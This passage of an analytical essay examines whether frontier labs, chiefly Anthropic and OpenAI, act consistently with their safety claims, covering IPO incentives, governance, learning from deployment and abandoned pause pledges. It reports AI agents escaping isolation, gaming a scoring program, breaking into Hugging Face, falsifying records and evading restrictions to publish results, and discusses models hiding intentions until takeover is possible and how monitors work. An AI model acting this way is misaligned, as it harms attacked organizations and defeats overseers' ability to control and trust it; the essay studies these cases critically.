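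The delay was a sacrifice for Anthropic, which might have had the success that ChatGPT had. It gave everyone else a few months of calm at most. It also gives some support to the replaceability argument, because OpenAI released a chatbot before the end of the year, after Anthropic had declined to.

Amodei's second example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic funded a team for about four years while the work had no commercial value, and it published the results for competitors to use. The expense would be modest for Anthropic today, but the company was smaller then.

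Withholding Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic more. Bau contrasts it with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be fine. He thought OpenAI had nothing at stake then, and the gesture felt like theater to him. In April 2026 Anthropic had a capable product, a growing business selling AI to programmers and a fierce competitor, and it still told most customers they couldn't have the model. Bau wrote that the race to the top was working, "at least so far". About two months later, in June, Anthropic released a similar model for general use with added safeguards. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's aim of giving defenders a head start, but we can't infer from it how the company would handle a delay of two years.

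Anthropic also lost government business in the Pentagon dispute, and it warned investors that the fight could hurt its reputation however it ends. The training delay that Amodei disclosed in November is another sacrifice. Together these cases make it hard to maintain that safety is only advertising for Anthropic. But in each case the company took a loss it could bear and kept competing at the frontier.

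### Being ahead speeds everyone up

People who cared about safety have also sped up the field. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Amodei and other safety-minded researchers helped develop it, and it played a large part in turning raw language models into chatbots that people wanted to use, including ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the safety community often debates whether this "really" was safety research, but argued that later safety methods, including Constitutional AI, depended on it. Both sides are right about what happened, but they disagree about whether the safety benefits justified speeding up the field.

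Anthropic at first tried not to push the frontier forward. In 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it had waited to release Claude until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its peers on most common tests. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was good enough at hacking to alarm the company, and in September Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race.

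Anthropic moved from deliberately staying behind the best public model to competing for first place, while keeping the same theory. That shift is more useful to look at than a count of its records on capability tests, which wouldn't measure how much the company has accelerated AI. A record set a week before a rival's next model would have matched it changes little, and a popular product can draw in billions of dollars without setting any record.

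Amodei concedes that being in the lead strengthens the race to the top but also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

That footnote matters more than he suggests. Suppose that as a close second, Anthropic would remove 5 percentage points of risk through its example and its research, and add 2 by speeding up its rivals. As the leader, it would remove 6 and add 5. The world would be safer with the company than without it in either position, so its founding theory would be true. But moving from second place to first would add 2 points of risk. To justify leading, Amodei has to show that the lead itself does more good than harm, not just that Anthropic reduces the risk compared with not existing.

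Different numbers could easily support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps nobody copies the second-best lab, or a leader can wait when a follower can't. In Armstrong's model of the race, a leader with a big enough advantage can take full precautions and still win, which supports the second idea. But this only helps if the leader uses its advantage for precautions, and Anthropic has mostly used its advantage to remain the leader.

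### A trillion-dollar company

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want to be first. It told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI, and that capabilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reported. Because taking the lead would serve both its safety strategy and its profits, the company ought to be suspicious of its own reasoning. Matuschak noted in the 2023 essay that Anthropic said nothing about the incentives its founders, funders and employees would face, although those incentives would all push toward going faster.

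Those incentives are now enormous. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day of trading but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders owns more than $20 billion in shares and that the 5,300 employees together hold about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. An employee deciding whether a model needs two more months of testing now has a lot of money at stake in the decision.

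Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on the company than its shareholders do, though shareholders have received much of the attention. Anthropic has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing power, according to Mills, and some agreements require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. Failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate. They make sense if the company keeps growing very fast, but a long pause would stop much of that growth, and the company would still owe the payments.

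Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering. The offering raised another $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company, and a private sale raised $26 billion more. That money could pay for a delay of many months. Amodei made this argument on the day of the listing, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure.

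Karpf had objected two months earlier that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did delay its own offering, as Altman said in September. But Karpf assumes that going public makes the danger worse. It could reduce the danger if the money lets Anthropic wait when a poorer company would have to release its model, though nobody will know whether it does until waiting becomes expensive.

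Anthropic's IPO filing spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is written for investors, but it is still strange to see the end of humanity treated as something that might affect the share price.

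### The safeguards

Anthropic has two legal protections against pressure from investors. One is its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An ordinary company's directors would risk a lawsuit if they gave up large profits for safety, but Anthropic's would have a good defense. The law allows them to put safety first but doesn't require them to. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the public it is meant to protect.

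The other protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three. They also hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote, so outside investors can't remove them for being too cautious.

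The trust's power depends on how hard it is to dissolve. NPR reports that dissolving it requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for a couple of months of testing, in which the founders and employees join forces to neutralize the trustees. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Requiring all seven founders to agree helps protect the trust, because any one of them could block its dissolution. But the founders and employees all have the same reason to worry about the share price.

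Mowshowitz also doubts the trust because it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee. He knows a great deal about institutions under stress, but if the board has to decide whether a model is hiding its objectives, he will have to rely on others' judgment, probably including that of Anthropic's own researchers.

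Anthropic's structure protects the founders from Wall Street quite well but gives the public much less protection from the founders. Whether the company resists commercial pressure depends mainly on a few people, now extremely rich, who have so far been willing to make sacrifices for safety.

### What would show that the strategy had failed

Amodei writes that the company's track record validates its overall strategy. His claim would be more convincing if he had said what kind of record would have counted against the strategy.

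A catastrophe caused by an Anthropic model would be strong evidence against the company's strategy, but it would come too late to be useful. If another lab caused one, Anthropic could say that it would have happened sooner without its influence. If nothing terrible happens, alignment may have been easier than people feared. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that, until very powerful systems exist, a world in which alignment is unsolvable might look like one in which it is easy.

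Amodei told the CFR audience that the years since he left OpenAI had been almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. But the race to the top is supposed to make OpenAI behave more like Anthropic. If it works perfectly, the labs will end up equally careful, and comparing them will show no difference. A large lasting difference would make Anthropic look better than OpenAI, but it would also mean that Anthropic's example has had little effect.

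The research part of Anthropic's strategy is failing if each new model is harder to check than the last and the company trains the next one anyway, which is close to what it warned investors might happen. The race to the top is failing if rivals drop an expensive precaution and lose neither staff nor customers. It would be a bad sign for the legal part if Anthropic worked to weaken a limit on recursive self-improvement that independent experts supported. And if the most worried employees keep leaving while the company's plans stay the same, Anthropic is no longer getting much benefit from having hired them.

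The hardest test would come if Anthropic couldn't tell whether a new model was safe, a rival was about to release one just as capable, and Anthropic would lose its lead by waiting. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development by itself, because it thinks the whole industry has to do so together. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing didn't depend on the rest of the industry joining in. If Anthropic released the model because a rival was about to, it would be doing what any other lab would do, and the main reason for having a safety-focused company at the frontier would be gone. If it waited and its rivals didn't, it would have kept its promise, but the race to the top would have failed when it mattered most.

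## Learning to make AI safe by building it

A company that can't tell whether its new model is safe may still make the next one safer by studying what this one does wrong. Flying became safe in much the same way, as investigators worked out why planes crashed and manufacturers fixed the causes. Many people at the labs expect AI to improve like this, which gives them a reason to keep building regardless of what their rivals do.

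### Learning from release and learning from study

OpenAI releases successive models to find and fix problems while they are still small, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains the reasoning. The company used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one jump, from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. In that case, developers could only practice for the jump by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, which is how OpenAI explains its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers can learn from each one about the next. On this view, releasing models makes AI safer because developers learn from misuse that testers didn't think of, and everyone else gets time to adapt.

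Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the statement encourages OpenAI to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His worry is reasonable because a company that learns from releases can always say that one more release would teach it something. But OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may have to keep some future models in secure settings or give them only to trusted users.

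Amodei's argument for building AI relies more on studying models than on releasing them. He likened studying the models of 2023 to studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Current models do all of these things, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

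Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a good answer to anyone who wanted researchers to spend 2023 studying deception in models that could barely deceive. But it exaggerates how little they could have learned, since Anthropic was already citing research on large models as a major reason for its existence. The comparison also suggests that researchers may learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026. Amodei could reply that bacteria have no psychology at all, whereas today's models do deceive people. Researchers can therefore study the kinds of deception these models attempt, but not the kinds they are still too weak to try.

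If researchers have hardly begun to learn from the models they have, they don't need a stronger one yet. The argument for building AI in order to learn from it then favors building a model and studying it for a long time, which is roughly what Amodei wants to do with the extra year or two he hopes to gain.

### Four conditions

Learning by building makes AI safer only if:

1. Errors show themselves, so that developers know there is something to fix.
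2. The errors are survivable.
3. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
4. Learning keeps pace with capability, so that developers understand one system before the next arrives.

Aviation meets all four conditions. Plane crashes are obvious, even a terrible one leaves almost everyone else alive to investigate, the same physics applies to the next airliner, and a new design takes years. Leaded gasoline failed the first condition for decades because it poisoned people slowly while their engines ran well. A lab leader who relies on this defense has to believe that AI meets all four conditions and that future models will too.

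### Five generations of models

Suppose a lab builds five generations of models, and the first has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (these numbers are invented). To find the chance of getting through all five safely, multiply together the chances of getting through each one. If the risk never changes, that is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. The total depends heavily on what happens to the risk along the way:

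| From one generation to the next | Risk in each generation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The risk stays the same | 5% every time | 23% |
| Lessons halve the risk | 5%, 2.5%, 1.3%, 0.6%, 0.3% | 9% |
| Rising capability multiplies it by 1.5 | 5%, 7.5%, 11.3%, 16.9%, 25.3% | 52% |
| Both happen at once | 5%, 3.8%, 2.8%, 2.1%, 1.6% | 14% |

If rising capability makes each model 1.5 times as dangerous as the last, lessons have to remove a third of the risk each time to hold it at 5 percent per model. That isn't good enough for a company that plans to go on building, because the cumulative risk passes 50 percent at the fourteenth generation and keeps climbing. If lessons instead make each model half as risky as the last, the cumulative risk stays below 10 percent however many generations follow. More than half of that risk comes from the first model, which the lab builds before it has learned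 anything.

The first row is the roll of dice with fixed odds that Amodei objects to.

The example also assumes that every generation is dangerous enough to teach something about the next. But GPT-2 couldn't have killed everyone, however badly OpenAI had trained it. The true risk could be more like zero for each of the first four generations and 25 percent for the fifth, in which case four harmless generations would be no evidence that the fifth was safe.

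### The objection that there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think we face something like this last sequence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can notice mistakes and change the system before an AI could overpower humanity, but after that the AI must never try to kill us, because it would succeed. So developers have to work out their methods before that point, and the methods have to work the first time after it.

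The authors compare this to testing whether your co-worker Bob would be a good dictator by letting him play dictator of your town. Bob's neighbors can still beat him up, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that would lose a fight with humanity likewise has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, but that reason disappears once it would win. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it could win, or read its intentions from its internal workings. But to apply the results to a much smarter system, they would need a theory of how AI minds change as they develop, and nobody could fully test that theory in advance.

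Yudkowsky later defended the argument with examples from engineering and war. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth, so that engineers could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In 1982 an update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky observes that the mistake had destroyed the means of correcting mistakes. An AI that started resisting changes to its goals would leave its developers in a similar position.

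The best-known reply from inside a lab is Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that developers will have many chances to get safety right before mistakes can end the world. He expects AI to improve continuously and to take on bigger jobs gradually, like an intern who becomes a manager. If models were developing a tendency to pursue their own goals, he argues, it would cause growing harm long before any model could take over. To give no warning, misaligned models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while being imperfect at everything else. With many copies running from several companies, some would probably slip up.

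Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, made a related criticism in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She wrote that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

But steady progress can still lead to a sudden change in behavior. One commenter on Barak's post imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once that chance reaches 23 percent. It behaves perfectly for 22 days. The company could provoke it into acting early by making it overestimate its chances by five points. It would then act on day 18, when its true chance was 18 percent, but the company would still have to survive the attempt and work out what to do next. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about France in 1940. The French had studied the last war and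 spent years building fortifications. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defenses between battalions.

Another commenter pointed out that the models researchers catch may be the wrong ones to study. If models above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, and taking over requires far more ability than that, researchers would catch only the less capable models, whose weaknesses the dangerous ones might not share. One of Barak's co-authors added that companies will train models against whatever misbehavior they observe. The observed rate of misbehavior could then fall to zero and look like progress even if no one had fixed the underlying problem.

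Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there has to be a first time and that no safe test can fully stand in for it, but that doesn't tell us how likely failure is. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and Barak complains that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the many that worked. Astronauts landed on the moon at the first attempt. Still, NASA understood gravity and rocket engines far better than anyone understands a large AI model, and Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for superintelligence. With so little theory, many years of practice on weaker models would provide some reassurance, but a few months would provide very little.

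Barak also accepts that humanity could fail, writing that it is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". He disagrees with the book mainly about whether we would foresee the failures, and the summer of 2026 provided some evidence on that.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives an example of the company's method working. It describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. When some employees started using the model, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't predicted. In one case it spent an hour getting around its restrictions to post results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only within the company.

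OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI recreated the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then let some employees use the model again, and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The errors were visible and survivable, and the company had time to learn from them. OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

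The same day, its investigators connected OpenAI's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

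Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the program scoring them. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scoring worked. Some refused to take part because they considered it unethical, but most of those that found the other agents joined them, including some that had recognized that the attack was wrong. None of this could have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to beat.

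### Whether anyone was learning

The errors were visible, but OpenAI was slow to recognize what they meant. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was, so the tests resumed and the attack followed within days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19.

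OpenAI already had a system for monitoring what its models write as they reason, but wasn't using it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they might not do as well with a different one.

Outside investigators also struggled to establish what had happened. At least 7 percent of the records they examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and one of them recalls that they discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate records only on the second-to-last day. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on an AI model to analyze it, and that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate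 lies but couldn't rule them out. Developers can't learn much from an error if only copies of the model involved can read all the evidence.

The incident was survivable largely because the agents' goals were so limited. Amodei thinks a more capable group with similar motives could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worried in September that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much milder. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating developers were reporting six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, and she isn't sure that developers will get such a clear warning again.

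Developers' record is worst on carrying lessons over from one system to the next. OpenAI notes that models have exploited loopholes in their scoring for at least a decade. In its old example, a program playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Developers have put a lot of work into the problem since then and have fixed many particular cases, but the same basic fault has now led hundreds of agents to break into another company.

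Days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. It wants the companies to keep systematic records and allow independent investigations of the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face investigation was a start, but its agreed scope left out how the behavior had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

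OpenAI made substantial fixes. Besides pausing some training, it now monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. If the monitor raises a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Anthropic responded to the incidents by bringing in outside evaluators and calling for slower development.

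The companies did learn from their mistakes, but much of what OpenAI learned, such as to monitor its tests and pass warnings on to the people in charge, didn't require a more powerful model. It found afterwards that the ordinary setup for its public products can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI had already built this safeguard but hadn't used it when testing some of its models' most dangerous abilities.

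The incident favors Barak in his dispute with the book. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might take over, had told Barak that a useful warning would be an AI scheming against its own company, taking over its data center and then getting caught. He didn't expect this to happen, but if it happened repeatedly, developers would have several chances to learn how to control AI that powerful. In July 2026, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI caught them. This only partly matches the warning, because the agents weren't plotting against the company, but they did fail visibly before they could do anything irreversible. Barak also predicted that failures would keep growing if alignment wasn't going well, and they have.

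### Less time to learn

Recursive self-improvement threatens the fourth condition most directly, because it brings the next model sooner. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Quartz reported that in June, when Claude was already contributing more than 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

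The five-generation example can show how much timing matters. Suppose again that the first model carries a 5 percent risk and that rising capability makes each model 1.5 times as dangerous as the last. This time, each year of study between models halves the risk.

| Time between generations | Total risk over five generations |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% |
| 1 year | 14% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 36% |

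The researchers are equally good in every row, and the models are equally powerful. Only the time between them changes.

AI could also make safety research faster. If it doubled the speed, researchers would do a year's work in six months, and the total would stay at 14 percent. OpenAI hopes to use more intelligent models to help align their successors, though it says nobody has proved that this will work. It also says there is reason to expect safety to fall behind, because safety is harder to measure than an ability like solving math problems, and so harder to improve by optimization. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have investigated such a large incident in six days without AI, but it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

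Barak considered how full self-improvement might proceed if each model needed half as much computation as the one before. If the first took eight months to train, the next would take four, then two, and so on, with every later generation arriving within 16 months of the start. He used the example to show that even an optimistic version wouldn't happen instantly, and he doubted in 2025 that AI was heading that way, partly because new chips and data centers take time to build. But 16 months leaves very little time to learn from so many models. OpenAI shut down its tests nearly eight weeks after the first sighting of its agents' unauthorized messages. The third model in Barak's example would take about that long to train, and the fourth only a month.

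## Promises to stop or slow down, and what became of them

Climbers on Everest usually agree on a turnaround time before they leave camp. If they haven't reached the summit by then, they go down, however close they are. They decide in advance because they know they will be tired, excited and bad at judging danger near the top.

Lab leaders can promise to stop or slow down under stated conditions. Such promises are a good test of whether their actions fit their beliefs. If they build only because they think the risk is manageable, they should be able to say what would convince them that it isn't. If nothing would, they are building for some reason other than their estimate of the risk.

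A leader's condition for stopping should also match his reason for building. If he trusts his company's precautions, the condition should concern those precautions, such as a test that a model might fail. A leader who builds because rivals would do it anyway can consistently refuse to stop alone, but he should be ready to stop when they do. Since 2023, the labs' promises have come to depend less on how safe their own models are and more on what other companies do.

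### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

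Few companies have ever promised, as OpenAI did in its charter, to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. The promise also fits the fear of a race that led to OpenAI's founding, since the leader has less reason to hurry if another lab drops out and helps it. But OpenAI kept every judgment for itself, including whether the rival was careful enough and whether its odds of success were better than even. In the same charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. A company that has spent years and billions of dollars on staying in front will probably find reasons to think that its rival doesn't qualify.

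In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

By 2026 someone could have argued that the condition in OpenAI's charter for stepping aside was close to being met. Anthropic described safety as its purpose and was at or near the front of the field, and Hassabis thought human-level AI was close. If OpenAI had taken the clause seriously, it would have owed the public an explanation of why Anthropic didn't count. Instead, it published new principles in April 2026 that, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, no longer mention stepping aside for a rival. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a broader shift of focus since the charter, toward the economic benefits of AI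 and who receives them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, much as laboratories use biosafety levels for dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. It committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

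No other lab had come as close to setting in advance a point at which it would stop. The condition concerned Anthropic's own precautions, and a company that builds because it trusts its precautions ought to offer such a condition. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy that it was adopting unilaterally.

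The promise's weak point was that Anthropic hadn't yet written the upper levels. Anthropic admitted that its ASL-4 measures might depend on "unsolved research problems", and promised only to write them before it reached ASL-3. It had therefore promised to stop at a threshold it would define later, when it would have a much better idea of what it would lose by stopping.

Even so, the policy changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show convincingly that its newest model wouldn't help people make chemical or biological weapons. Those protections needed work from many busy departments, and a public promise gave them a reason to cooperate. That month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without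 safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

A month earlier, OpenAI had added a very different condition to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really grown and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

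This turns the replaceability argument into company policy, and for misuse it makes some sense. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to build a biological weapon, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to explain it. The argument makes less sense for loss of control. Suppose a rival's system has a 5 percent chance of escaping human control. If OpenAI then releases a system with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping, it nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, to almost 10 percent.

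If every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab could set the standard for all the others, since each would only have to be slightly more careful than that lab. The requirement not to add meaningful risk would prevent this if the labs applied it strictly. But each lab would judge its own contribution and could dismiss it as too small to matter, just as each bandit in Glover's example thought that taking one bean made no difference.

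### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the company's update log, version 3.0 was a "comprehensive rewrite". Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its models are, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for making them safer. The strict requirements for very capable models became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't meet those requirements.

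Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had been pushing for this change since February 2025. He explained his reasons at length, speaking for himself, not the company.

Karnofsky's most practical reason was that Anthropic couldn't have kept the promise without stopping, possibly for years. The next levels would have required it to protect its models from the best government hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build those defenses in time while developing AI at a competitive speed.

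He also thought that pausing alone would do little good, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. He expected Anthropic to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where it could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. This had already happened with biological weapons. Nine months after turning on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large controlled trial. He feared that a lab that paused on such evidence would seem to be crying wolf and might even help its rivals raise money.

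The old policy also made it harder for staff to assess models honestly, because they knew that placing a model above a certain threshold might force the company to stop. Karnofsky didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment, but he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below the threshold. He hoped that demanding but achievable goals would work better, just as a 5K runner goes faster when she tries to beat her own record rather than the world record.

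A safety commitment offers no protection if a company changes it on seeing that it is about to break it. Karnofsky would answer that the people who wrote Anthropic's 2023 policy had no experience of the situation they were planning for. He regards the policy as a first draft and says a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. He accepts that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for giving them that impression. This understates the company's responsibility, because Anthropic had singled out the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

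His point about honesty is a good one, but it doesn't mean Anthropic had to drop the consequence. It could have let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky worried that suitable reviewers would be hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends at the nonprofits that could do the job, or might donate to them. That obstacle turned out to be smaller than it looked, because Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company less than seven months later. Those evaluators can't order a pause, however.

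For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, not knowing whether a model is dangerous seems like a better reason to wait than to continue. Anthropic's old policy required it to wait if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough for a model. The new policy lets it go ahead if it explains its reasoning and how its safeguards compare with competitors'.

People also objected that Anthropic, by going first, would encourage other labs to abandon their promises. Karnofsky thought an open revision would do less damage than breaking the promise at the last minute. He didn't believe a policy like this would make any frontier company pause or slow down much on its own. If he was right, the old promise gave the public false comfort, and dropping it at least showed governments that they couldn't leave the matter to companies.

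He still thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. The document may help him notice when those circumstances arise, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the company is being consistent.

### A pause that everyone joins

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought he would. This is consistent with building in the meantime, but it commits him to very little, because a single holdout would release him. His answer would be more useful if he said how many of the leading labs would have to join.

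In June 2026, Anthropic's head of internal research, Marina Favaro, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, published a call for a coordinated slowdown or pause, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on June 4. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes that phrase and finds it hard to take seriously. According to Fortune (2026), the pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, which is a lower bar than requiring every lab to stop.

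Anthropic's call for a pause was only an outline. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that the labs would still have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the company short on specifics. It quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

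OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should set the rules. Both companies had a point, but together their positions left nobody responsible for slowing down, because Anthropic was waiting for the other labs, OpenAI was waiting for the government, and the government wanted to go faster.

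By July 28, 1,134 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking Washington to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That leaves 18 for all other companies, including Musk's. About a quarter of the signatures were anonymous.

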